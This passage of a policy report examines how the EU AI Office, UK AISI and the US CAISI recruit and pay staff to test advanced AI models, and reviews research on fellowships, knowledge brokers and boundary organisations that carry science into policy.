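|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 145 in July 2026, with 38 in the AI safety unit | More than 100 technical staff in July 2026 | Less than a third of UK AISI's total in July 2026 |
| Money | €46.5 million, as reported in 2025 | About £66 million a year | $10 million in fiscal 2026, plus about $5 million from a loan |
| Who can apply | EU citizens who know two EU languages | Nearly any nationality for many technical roles | Mostly US citizens, as in other federal offices |
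| Power over developers | Can demand information and impose fines | None | None |
| Where it sits | European Commission | Science ministry | Commerce Department, with informal reporting to the White House |

### Counting the EU AI Office's staff

The European Commission planned to open its AI Office in June 2024 with more than 140 staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Six months later it had only about 85, of whom about 30 worked on the AI Act, the German MEP Axel Voss wrote in *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024). By September 2025 it had more than 125 and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. In July 2026 it had 145, so it took about two years to reach its planned opening size and was still about 15 short of its target for the end of 2025.

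Counts of the European Commission staff who work on the most capable AI models differ mainly because they cover different units. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who counted 34 people in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety, two of six teams. The safety unit deals with risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, so it is the closest match for the 36-person team described in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had earlier told a member of the European Parliament that the unit had more than 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*). *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis)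 gives a combined figure of 71 for the two units. A fair estimate is 36 to 40 people assessing advanced models and about 70 enforcing the Act overall, including lawyers.

The extra posts have caused more confusion, partly because the proposed number is also 38. At the end of July 2026, an AP story described the EU as expanding the office with 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies, but Soares reported that the 38 posts were a proposal that still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) confirms that the posts depend on the budget. It estimates about 40 contract posts over the whole of 2027, which the Commission may postpone or cancel once the budget is known. These are probably the same posts, with the number rounded. The application deadline was 8 September, so nobody hired through this call could have been at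 work when enforcement began on 2 August.

Eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to the Czech site AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). That is more than four times the figure of 36. If both units count, the 40 contract posts would bring the total to about 110 by the end of 2027, provided the funding comes through and nobody leaves.

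### Fixed pay and a small pool in Brussels

The AI Office cannot simply raise an offer to win a candidate. In 2025 it advertised salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, on which staff pay little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the pay would be good in almost any other sector but does not compete with what AI experts can earn. András Baneth, who advises on EU staffing, blamed rigid pay scales.

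The EU has a better-paid route, but it is no quicker. In September 2026 its recruitment office opened a competition for 240 AI specialists across EU bodies, with pay from €8,911 a month, according to *Κομισιόν* on the Greek site Insider.gr. All candidates, including experienced evaluators, first sit tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning, then a multiple-choice paper on their own field, and then a written test.

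Citizenship and language rules narrow the field further. Applicants for the 2027 posts must be EU citizens with thorough knowledge of one official EU language and satisfactory knowledge of a second. Baneth thinks there is also an unwritten wish to balance the 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal, of the think tank Interface, called the pool of European AI talent "very small" and said that many of the best people go to the United States or to AI hubs such as London and Paris. The citizenship rule also excludes most British nationals, including many of the government testers nearest to Brussels. Even so, one early member of the AI Office's safety unit came from UK AISI, and at least two of the office's staff went to UK AISI in 2025.

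Hiring takes several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, said some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Applications for the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. The post was still empty the following September, and Politis reported only in August 2026 that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, had the job. For the 2027 posts, candidates must register with the EU's recruitment office and fill in a separate form. The Commission stores these forms, searches them whenever a vacancy comes up, and may invite the best matches to a multiple-choice test or an interview. Passing the test does not guarantee a job offer.

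In its 2027 call, the Commission also divides the bridging role among case teams of technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. Knowledge of EU policy is a bonus for the technologists, while the lawyers must already understand legal problems related to AI. The Commission asks both groups to be able to explain complex technical ideas clearly. It can therefore require less of each recruit, but someone in each team must be able to tell when a lawyer has misunderstood a test.

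The office also pays for outside expertise. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender for help assessing the risks of general-purpose models. Barnow and colleagues expect employers who cannot find staff to contract work out, among other responses. Contractors help run tests, but officials still have to judge their reports.

### Britain's exception for technical staff

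UK AISI faced many of the same obstacles in 2024 and got around some of them. The civil service normally has to fill posts through fair and open competition, which takes time. The candidates the institute wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, can legally exempt appointments from this requirement when the needs of the service justify it. The institute's parent ministry argued that the work was urgent and that the skills did not exist elsewhere in government.

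The regulator then tried a new "class approval", in which it approves a type of post and the conditions for filling it. The institute can then hire people who meet those conditions without seeking approval for each one. In return, the institute puts candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews, reports regularly, and lets the regulator publish the names of people appointed at senior pay levels. The regulator later allowed more exceptions and extended the method to other organisations.

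The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 such appointments at the institute, which the ministry reported between April and October 2025. All were temporary, with an approval lasting 24 months. Most were for engineers, researchers and technical managers, including heads of testing and alignment. The closest to a bridging role was a "technical engagement lead". The list covers only senior pay levels, so the institute may have hired others through the same route.

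A March 2026 advertisement for a bridging role at the AI Security Institute was very different. The *Strategy Lead* was to lead advice to ministers on AI security and translate between the institute's technical work and political audiences. The institute filled this post through ordinary open competition, at a salary of £54,415 to £64,995, and expected new entrants to start at the bottom of the range. It wanted "a seasoned Whitehall operator" with experience of advising ministers or senior officials. It required no background in AI, only the ability to grasp technical material quickly. One interview exercise was a ministerial briefing of up to two pages on a current AI issue.

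The exception helps the institute recruit people who run tests, while at least one job that turns their findings into advice stays on ordinary terms. This may be reasonable, since Whitehall already employs many people who can brief a minister. But an evaluator who moved to the strategy team could take a large pay cut, and an official who learned to read evaluations would have little financial reason to stay.

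### A small budget in Washington

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. It also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* therefore puts this year's total at about $15 million and the British institute's funding at almost six times as much. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, from November 2026, leaves out the loan and puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's. Both comparisons roughly fit a British budget of £66 million (about $88 million). CAISI's regular budget would pay 33 people at $300,000 each, the top of the range that Transluce offered, and leave nothing for computing.

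In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources". He said that government recruiting is difficult, and that hiring testing experts is even harder because they could easily make more money in the private sector. He wanted an organisation that could attract talented people "for tours of duty". By one account that CNA relays, the Commerce Secretary had invited him around April to help manage CAISI, which would have given him both first-hand knowledge of its hiring problems and a reason to want a larger budget.

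Congress has discussed a larger budget for CAISI. A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would write the office into law and authorise $20 million a year for it. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, but Congress would still have to provide the money through its annual spending laws. Obernolte thinks the office will eventually need closer to $100 million, slightly more than the British institute gets. He said he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet know exactly what the office would need. A House rule may also have played a part. According to Transformer's sources, it stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, expected $20 million to let CAISI do much the same work "maybe a little bit better".

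### What similar work pays elsewhere

Kratsios was right that government pays less, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the job. The dollar figures below use exchange rates from 2025 and 2026 news reports.

| Work | Employer | Yearly pay in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Advising ministers on AI security | UK AISI, 2026 | $73,000 to $87,000 |
| Jobs at the AI Office | EU AI Office, 2025 | $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed |
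| AI specialist, through the EU-wide competition | EU bodies, 2026 | From about $126,000, lightly taxed |
| Staff below the senior leaders | UK AISI, 2026 | Up to $195,000 |
| Director of the institute | UK AISI, 2026 | $135,000 to $219,000 |
| Governance and policy fellow | Transluce, 2026 | $200,000 to $300,000 |
| Technical work | Leading AI companies, 2025 | Often $1 million or more, including shares |

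The British salary ceiling of £145,000, reported by The New York Times in May 2026, is less than a fifth of a million-dollar package. No plausible government salary would close that gap, so anyone who leaves a leading laboratory for a testing institute must have reasons other than pay. The newspaper found that many of the British institute's staff had turned down multimillion-dollar offers.

The gap is smaller for bridging roles, but governments may find it more damaging. The institute's highest technical salaries almost reach the bottom of Transluce's range, while its strategy post pays less than half that minimum. A person with both skills could at least double their pay by moving to a third-party evaluator and still work on public safety. This comparison rests on one British and one American advertisement, and professional salaries are generally higher in the United States. The British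 post also includes an employer pension contribution of nearly 29 per cent. Even so, a ministry may lose its advisers to a non-profit before an AI company makes them an offer.

### Short terms, vetting and politics

Even when a government fills a post, the person may not stay long. British exceptions last two years, and the AI Office's contracts start at one year and can total no more than six. Short terms have advantages. People accept lower pay more easily when they know it is temporary, and recent laboratory experience matters because testing methods change quickly.

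Fixed terms do more harm in bridging roles than in testing. An engineer can run useful tests within weeks of arriving, but UK AISI's chief scientist moved only gradually from narrow technical advice to broad questions. Someone on a two-year term may leave just as officials begin to trust their judgement, and the next recruit has to start again. The AI Office's six-year limit allows more time, but it would still force out an adviser who had become good at the job and wanted to stay.

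Citizenship and vetting rules become stricter as a job gets closer to ministers. UK AISI can hire nearly any nationality for many technical roles, and an American leads the team that attacks models' safeguards. But the strategy post offered no visa sponsorship and required a security check. It was open mainly to British and Irish citizens, and to Commonwealth citizens and Europeans who already had the right status in Britain. Officials have good reason to vet people who advise on national security, but these rules mean the strategy post has a smaller pool of candidates as well as a lower salary.

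American staff also risk losing their jobs for political reasons. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. Transformer reports that the White House removed him after four days, and attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. According to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*, the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted the company in February because it refused to loosen safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising where he had worked.

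*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account, from people familiar with the matter, in which Burns was still completing the formalities of joining when the department selected Chris Fall instead. The two accounts disagree about whether Burns had started the job, but in both the department chose him and then replaced him.

Fall, a former Energy Department official, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official indicated the appointment had always been interim. By SAN's count, he was the third head the office had lost in about a year. The director of NIST took over temporarily. In November, AP reported that people had left the office, that it still had no permanent leader, and that it had stopped publishing its research. The halt in publishing gives scientists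 who would want to publish again after leaving government another reason not to join.

The effect of this instability on ordinary staff is less clear. AP does not say how many people left, and in July Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, was still the office's head of AI safety. Transformer wrote that many people considered the office's technical talent among the strongest in Washington. But a researcher considering giving up a laboratory salary could reasonably conclude from Burns's case that they too might lose the new job because of a previous employer.

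### Recruiting from the companies under test

Governments need people who know how laboratories train and test models, and many of those people have worked for the companies whose models governments want to test. They may still have friends at a former employer, hope to return, or own shares and so stand to gain from a mild report. Short terms make these conflicts of interest worse, because someone hired for two years will soon need another job, and the companies whose models they have been testing pay best.

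Officials can sell their shares in AI companies to remove some conflicts of interest, but they may give up large gains. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who co-founded UK AISI and now chairs it, sold his early stake in Anthropic after joining. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, as of May 2026, could soon be worth $900 billion. Hogarth called the decision to sell "expensive" but right. An engineer whose savings are mostly in company shares might decide differently. The AI Office applies conflict-of-interest rules to its contract posts too.

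If the reports about Burns's removal are correct, he lost the post because of his work history rather than any shares, so none of these rules would have protected him. Governments could exclude people from decisions about a former employer for a fixed period, which would do less harm than excluding them altogether. In a small office, however, that could leave nobody qualified to assess that company's models.

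### What UK AISI's record shows

The British institute has had more money than its counterparts, freer hiring rules for technical staff and fewer nationality restrictions. It grew from nothing in late 2023 to more than 100 technical staff and tested more than 30 advanced models, according to its parent ministry's annual report (DSIT, 2026). The New York Times put its total size at roughly 100 employees, but the institute had already reported about 250 in August 2025, of whom about 90 were technical. The newspaper may have counted only the technical staff.

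This is good evidence that a government can recruit testers without matching AI labs' pay, but the institute had several advantages at once, so it is harder to tell which mattered most. Hogarth credits its freedom from much of Whitehall's bureaucracy, which let it operate like a start-up. London also has far more AI researchers than Brussels, and CAISI's reputation suggests that interesting work and good colleagues attract some people even to a poorly funded office.

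Other problems have persisted despite the money. Adam Beaumont, a former AI chief at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director in September 2025 and was still interim the following May. The AI Security Institute's *Director AISI* advertised the permanent job in 2026 at £100,000 to £162,500. The top of that range is only £17,500 above the maximum pay for staff below the senior leaders, though the director must also run a large organisation and deal with ministers. Money also could not guarantee the institute access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that access was interrupted for 17 days after the White House's request to OpenAI and Anthropic.

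The advisory side has also grown less than the technical side. The strategy team had nine people in March 2026, while the institute had more than 100 technical staff a few months later. The institute was trying to expand the part of the team that deals with ministers and the department, which suggests that demand for advice was growing faster than the team could meet it. Nine people may still be enough, especially if senior scientists also brief ministers, as the chief scientist did.

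Retention is harder to judge than hiring because the published figures only count people joining. The two-year approvals on the regulator's 2025 list begin to expire around April 2027. The institute's headcount will be weaker evidence than how many of those 15 people stay in government afterwards and how many have by then learned to advise ministers as well as test models.

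## What have other fields learned about people who carry science into policy?

Medicine, farming and environmental regulation needed people to explain research to officials long before AI did. Social scientists have studied this work since the 1970s, and two teams have run controlled trials of it. Their findings suggest that part of the apparent shortage of people may be a shortage of organisations to employ them or of experienced colleagues to teach them.

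### Two communities, or many kinds of official?

In *The Two-Communities Theory and Knowledge Utilization* (1979), the social scientist Nathan Caplan argued that officials make little use of research because researchers and policymakers have different languages, values and reward systems. If Caplan was right, roles that bridge the two groups will stay hard to fill however many courses exist, because people who learn both languages still have to build careers in a community that rewards only one of them.

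Scholars and policymakers may also reason differently. *Only connect*, a commentary on social policy research, argues that scholars make rigorous but narrow arguments and say little about government, while policymakers think more broadly and pay more attention to experience of running programmes. A benchmark score presented on its own is an extreme case of the scholars' kind of argument.

Officials differ from one another more than Caplan's theory implies. *Do Policy Makers Use Academic Research?*, based on a survey of more than 2,000 Australian policy officials and 126 interviews, concludes that the idea of two communities may be misleading, because some officials value and use academic research much more than others. If the same is true of AI, a ministry may already employ people who would readily use evaluations. But an official who enjoys economics papers may not find a report on model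 testing useful.

### How much must an interpreter be able to do?

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans offer a reason to think that an adviser need not be an engineer. *Rethinking Expertise* (2007) distinguishes contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work fluently with specialists without being able to do it. Collins had spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves. In a test that *Nature* reported in 2006, he and a physicist answered the same technical questions, and most of the specialists who read the answers could not tell which was the sociologist.

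On this theory, employers who require advisers to know how to program may be shrinking the pool unnecessarily. Transluce's advertisement fits the theory well, since it asked for technical understanding and did not mention programming.

The theory also suggests that training is slow, because people acquire interactional expertise by talking with practitioners over a long period. Collins and Evans rank knowledge gained from reading papers below this expertise, because an outside reader cannot tell which papers specialists take seriously. An official who only studies published evaluations could learn to calculate a confidence interval without learning which benchmarks testers no longer trust. The number of testers with time to talk would then limit the supply of interpreters, a limit similar to the shortage of supervisors that AI safety employers describe. Collins is an extreme case, though,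 and an adviser can be useful without passing for a specialist.

### Advocates and honest brokers

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguishes issue advocates from honest brokers. An issue advocate uses science to steer decision-makers towards a preferred option. An honest broker widens, or at least clarifies, the range of options so that decision-makers can choose according to their own values. The difference becomes important when people disagree about values and more facts will not settle the matter. When a tornado is approaching, by contrast, everyone wants the same thing and needs only to know where it is heading. Pielke also warns against scientists who press for a policy while claiming only to report the science.

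Disputes about AI usually involve both conflicting values and uncertain facts. People in bridging roles end up making a recommendation, so they always narrow the choice a little. The invented memo about the software flaw recommended one option, but it also set out two others and the evidence that would favour each, so it stayed fairly close to honest brokering.

Pielke's distinction implies that a field can have plenty of people who argue well from test results and still lack people whom opposing politicians would trust to lay out the options. That kind of trust is probably scarce in the United States. An analysis of 25 years of policy documents, summarised by The Journalist's Resource, found that Democratic congressional committees and their allied think tanks cite very few of the same studies as their Republican counterparts. Pielke thought a group with varied views could act as an honest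 broker more easily than an individual, so one solution is to hire a team with mixed opinions instead of searching for a perfectly neutral person.

### Organisations that answer to both sides

The political scientist David Guston shifted attention from individuals to their employers. *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) defines a boundary organisation by three features. It helps to create things that scientists and policymakers can each use for their own purposes, such as a model or an assessment. It involves people from both sides, along with professional mediators. It is accountable to each side separately.

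American farm advice shows how the third feature works. Each county has an educator who explains university research to farmers and takes the farmers' problems back to the researchers. The university employs the educator, but an elected county committee helps set priorities and can recommend hiring or firing, so the educator is accountable to both.

In a later article, *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, Guston (2001) warns that blurring the line between science and politics can let either take over the other. Boundary organisations are supposed to prevent this by giving each side some control. Guston's theory predicts that bridging skills will be scarce where no such organisation exists to create the jobs and reward people for doing them. The workshop only looked for organisations that fitted the description and did not formally test whether they improved policy.

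### The Office of Technology Assessment

Guston's own example was the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). In the 1960s, members of Congress complained that they had to rely on the executive branch, which employed most of the experts, to judge technical programmes. Congress therefore created its own office in 1972. *The Office of Technology Assessment* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) describes a governing board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, and the director, who could not vote. The law barred OTA from running laboratories or test facilities, so its whole job was to interpret technical evidence for politicians. It produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents.

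Guston and colleagues say the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was neutral because it had to satisfy both parties. Critics still said that some of its reports were biased and that its studies took longer than legislators could wait. In 1995, a new Republican majority that wanted to cut government spending ended its funding. Senator Connie Mack said other agencies could supply the same information, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995). Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman on OTA's board, disagreed. The head of the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, said taking on OTA's work amid his own budget cuts was "not too feasible".

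From 2002 Congress directed the auditor to build up this kind of work anyway, and the auditor had produced 16 technology assessments by 2019. Comparing that with OTA's total of 750 overstates the loss, because OTA's total includes case studies and workshop proceedings, but rebuilding was slow. In 2019 the auditor set up a dedicated unit and planned to increase it from 49 analysts to 140.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed because Congress stopped funding it, not because it had run out of capable people, so this case fits the claim that posts are scarce better than the claim that candidates are. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, but that did not secure its funding. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to revive the office, but the final budget left the money out. The bill that would write CAISI, the American testing office, into law could likewise leave it authorized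 but unfunded.

Some legislators would like more independent research agencies. *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators* reports that all participants considered them the most effective and feasible way to get evidence used. Legislators who agree to an interview about research evidence probably value it more than their colleagues do.

### Fifty years of AAAS fellowships

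The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) instead lends scientists to the government for a year at a time. Its fellowships began with seven people in 1973. The 2024–25 class had 281, and the alumni network has 4,645 members, according to AAAS's *Program History*. Besides scientific ability, selectors in the early years looked for an interest in applying science to social problems, some experience of doing so, and an ability to work with people from varied backgrounds (Physics Today, 1977). Fellows had to find their own placements, with help from an orientation and an annual survey of Congress.

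The programme's growth suggests that scientists will take policy posts when somebody funds them. Whether the fellowship changes what they do afterwards is much less certain. AAAS reports that 76 per cent of alumni continued to advocate for specific policies, 84 per cent translate scientific content to address complex problems, and 88 per cent gained lasting professional connections. These figures appear to be self-reported, and AAAS gives no comparable ones for rejected applicants. People who compete for a year in government already care about policy, so many might have done the same things without the fellowship.

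No public study appears to have compared what AAAS fellows did with what they would have done without the programme. This gap is common among fellowships. In a Rita Allen Foundation report (2020), many staff of science engagement fellowships regretted the lack of evaluation, and The People Lab's *Getting your foot in the door* (2025) notes that rigorous evidence on public-sector fellowships is limited.

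A better evaluation is feasible. The People Lab, a research group at Harvard, uses online professional profiles to follow the careers of applicants to four other American programmes for up to 19 years. It is testing whether fellows are more likely than similar people to work in government. AAAS could do the same if it has kept its old applications. Such a study would also help people judge newer schemes, including the AI group that AAAS started in Congress in 2023.

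### A trial of knowledge brokers in Canada

A knowledge broker helps officials find, understand and use research. Many Canadian health organisations had hired brokers on little more than anecdotal evidence when Dobbins, Hanna and colleagues (2009) tested them in *A randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of knowledge translation and exchange*. The team invited all 141 public health departments in Canada, and 108 joined. It randomly assigned 36 departments to each of three groups for a year, to encourage them to use research on healthy body weight in children.

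The first group had access to a website of research reviews. The second group also received seven weekly emails, each with a link to one relevant review and a short summary written for people who run such programmes. The third group had all of this plus a broker, who contacted each department at least monthly, offered a site visit of one or two days and ran workshops.

The main outcome was each department's own rating, from 1 to 7, of how far research had influenced a recent decision. The three groups did not differ significantly. The second outcome was how many of 11 well-supported policies and programmes a department had in place:

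| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Website only | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Website and emails | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| Website, emails and broker | 6.5 | 6.1 |

The email group gained 1.7 more programmes than the website group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.0). The broker group did no better than the website group.

The evidence that the emails worked is weaker than it looks. The email group started about one programme behind the others, so part of its gain may only have been a return to normal. The broker group received the same emails but did not improve. Dobbins and colleagues suggest that a complicated service may have diluted the message, or that learning new skills slowed decisions down. The email group's gain could also be due to chance. *The effectiveness of knowledge translation strategies used in public health*, a 2012 review, covered five randomised trials, and only this one found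 significant differences in practice.

The brokers' failure doesn't prove that bridging roles are useless either. One full-time broker served 30 departments, or roughly eight working days a year for each, and about 30 per cent of the departments engaged little or not at all. In nearly a third of the departments, a different person answered the second survey. The result applies more directly to an outside organisation that hopes to advise dozens of offices with a few staff than to a ministry's own adviser, who would be there every day.

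The broker group improved most in departments that placed little value on research. In departments that valued it highly, the emails worked best and the broker group declined. If the pattern is real, a government testing institute whose readers already trust evaluations could do well with short, targeted summaries, while a ministry that has never used an evaluation would need a broker. But the analysis split a small trial into even smaller groups, so the pattern is only suggestive.

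### A trial in the US Congress

The second trial divided the bridging work among several people. In *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (2021), Crowley, Scott and colleagues tested a service, the Research-to-Policy Collaboration. Staff with experience of Congress ask an office what it is working on and what evidence it needs. They then train researchers who study that subject to deal with legislators, match a team of them to the office and arrange meetings. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* reports that the service received 79 requests for evidence in an earlier pilot with ten offices.

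The 2019 trial covered child and family policy. The team randomised 96 congressional offices and, separately, 226 researchers. Comparison offices received publicly available research materials. Over six months, the offices introduced 405 bills on children and families, 108 of which contained language about research evidence.

Crowley and colleagues report that 23.3 per cent more offices in the matched group than in the comparison group introduced at least one such bill. They do not make clear whether this is a relative difference or a gap in percentage points. Overall, 65 per cent of offices introduced such a bill, so with groups of equal size the rates would be about 72 and 58 per cent if the difference is relative, or 77 and 54 per cent if it is in percentage points. Some later accounts changed the claim. Penn State's *Connecting researchers and legislators can lead to policies that reflect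 scientific evidence* reports 23 per cent more bills, but the trial compared the number of offices that introduced them.

Staff in matched offices also placed 7 per cent more value on research as a way to understand issues, but did not value it more for directly shaping policy or defending a position already taken. Researchers' contact with policymakers fell significantly in the comparison group but not in the matched group.

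The outcome measure was generous, because a bill counted even if it only called for a study. Nobody tested whether the bills were better or whether more of them passed. The team had also developed the service it was testing. Still, the trial is the best available evidence that outside help can change how legislators write bills. The service did not depend on finding people with both skills, because staff who knew Congress worked alongside researchers who knew the evidence. A similar service for AI policy might therefore ease the shortage of people who have both skills, provided that someone on the team could tell when the two groups had misunderstood each other.

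### Evidence that expires

Both trials covered subjects where research stays useful for years. The seven reviews that Dobbins and colleagues promoted in 2005 dated from 1996 to 2004. At the doubling time METR reported in November 2026, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete would grow about tenfold during a one-year trial, so an adviser who emailed last year's evaluation summaries would mislead people.

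*Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers*, a 2020 review, notes that academic studies take years, while a policymaker may have only weeks or months to promote a measure. AI evaluations can be quick enough to meet that deadline, but their results can be out of date before a law takes effect. A useful summary would therefore include a date and the version of the model tested.

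Rapid change strengthens the case for using a person rather than a website or a series of emails, because an adviser can notice when a result no longer holds. It also makes a broker's relationships more valuable than any particular document. Neither trial tested this, because the brokers and researchers did not have to keep revising what they had said the month before.

### When the evidence comes from the companies

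Researchers who study child welfare rarely work for companies that laws based on their research would regulate. In AI, the developers hold most of the evidence and employ many of the people who understand it. An adviser could report a developer's results accurately and still mislead a minister, because the developer chose which results to share.

Moritz von Knebel calls this information capture. von Knebel, in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, distinguishes it from capture through money and jobs, and from the cultural kind, in which regulators come to see the industry as their own group. He compares five ways for AI regulators to learn from outsiders:

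| Method | What the regulator gains | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory sandbox, in which companies test products under supervision and looser rules | Direct experience of new systems | Favours the companies taking part; costly to run |
| Secondment, a temporary exchange of staff | Expertise inside the office | Staff may favour a future employer |
| Advisory council | Varied views, quickly and cheaply | Industry may dominate, or officials may ignore the advice |
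| Public consultation | Broad input and public scrutiny | Well-funded groups submit the most detailed evidence |
| Research partnership | Longer relationships, often with universities | The regulator may come to depend on its partners |

Von Knebel's warning about councils has a precedent in AI. Only four of the 52 members of the EU's expert group on AI ethics were ethicists, and the group dropped proposed "red lines" against uses such as autonomous weapons.

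The evidence on secondments is mixed. Some studies that von Knebel cites find that companies prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, which would give staff a reason to be strict. Others find that commissioners who later joined an industry became more favourable to it in their final year. He suggests barring regulators from working for companies they oversaw for at least two years, but concedes that this makes recruitment harder. UK AISI's technical staff on two-year terms could be barred for as long as they had worked there.

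The brief's main advice is to build expertise inside government and use several of the five methods together, since a regulator that only borrows knowledge becomes more dependent over time. It compares the methods' risks and benefits but does not measure which one teaches regulators most.

In the late 1970s, the US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry disagreed about the science of exhaust fumes, and neither trusted the other's research. Guston and colleagues recount that the two sides agreed to fund a Health Effects Institute, contributing about $3 million each. Both sides approved the members of its board, which then ran the institute independently. One committee chose and supervised the research, and another reviewed the results and published its criticisms alongside them.

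METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports do a similar job, but Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the first review. An institute modeled on the Health Effects Institute would take that power away from the developer. It would have to work faster than the Health Effects Institute did, though, because a 1993 National Academy of Sciences review praised the quality of that institute's research but found it lacking in relevance and timeliness.

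## What do fellowships and courses teach, and what comes of them?

Programmes that prepare people for AI policy differ mainly in where they place newcomers. A placement fellowship pays a person to work in a government office for a fixed time, a research fellowship supports a supervised project, and a short course teaches the basics to people who mostly keep their jobs. Almost all admit people who already know something useful and try to teach them what they lack, so what a programme teaches depends on whom it admits.

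### Working inside a government office

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, an American non-profit, places people who know AI, biotechnology or another new technology in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) gives the terms for 2027. Base pay is $78,000 for junior fellows, who stay six months and can go only to think tanks. Fellows with at least three years' experience or a doctorate get $130,000 and stay a year. A new senior level pays $190,000 or more, which is nearly the minimum Transluce offered for its bridging role.

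Applicants to Horizon's fellowship answer written questions, go through interviews and reference checks, and do a short paid work test. Horizon looks for technical knowledge, which can come from self-study, and doesn't require policy experience. It then trains fellows part-time for about three months in how the federal government works, memo writing and policy analysis. Fellows spend the next two months finding a host organization, which directs their work from then on.

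Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, arrived at this design after helping to hire staff at CSET, the Georgetown research centre. He said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that many applicants knew the technology well but had no policy experience, and hiring them felt risky. It was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. His experience suggests that Washington employers see technical knowledge as easier to add than policy experience.

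According to a Binghamton University recruitment notice, more than 90 per cent of Horizon's alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs, a figure that combines government offices with think tanks. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an earlier assessment for donors, found that everyone who had finished the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. All the fellows its staff interviewed said Horizon had influenced their decision to enter public service, but Founders Pledge still thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence.

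TechCongress has the narrower aim of putting technologists into Congress. According to its 2027 terms in *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship*, early-career fellows work for a member or committee from January to October at a rate of $78,000 a year. They research policy, help write legislation and prepare hearings. Most need two to six years' experience, which can include a recent graduate degree, and they don't need to have worked in government. For 2026, people with at least eight years of work or postgraduate study could serve a full year on $96,720, according to TechCongress' *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs*.

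Khan writes in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* that the programme is, in effect, "a master's in Congress". In its early years TechCongress looked for people with science or engineering backgrounds, but it has since admitted journalists, economists and public-health researchers. It has also begun to recruit specialists in climate, government services and science funding. These choices are sensible for Congress, but they mean that a fellow may know no more about testing AI than anyone else in the office.

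TechCongress had placed 130 fellows by December 2025, and 35 of them (27 per cent) had become full-time congressional staff, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). One of the latest, Connor Sandagata, became a policy adviser to Senator Cynthia Lummis on subjects including AI and export controls. TechCongress reports that more than two-thirds of its fellows stay in the public sector, so many of those who didn't join congressional staff presumably went to agencies.

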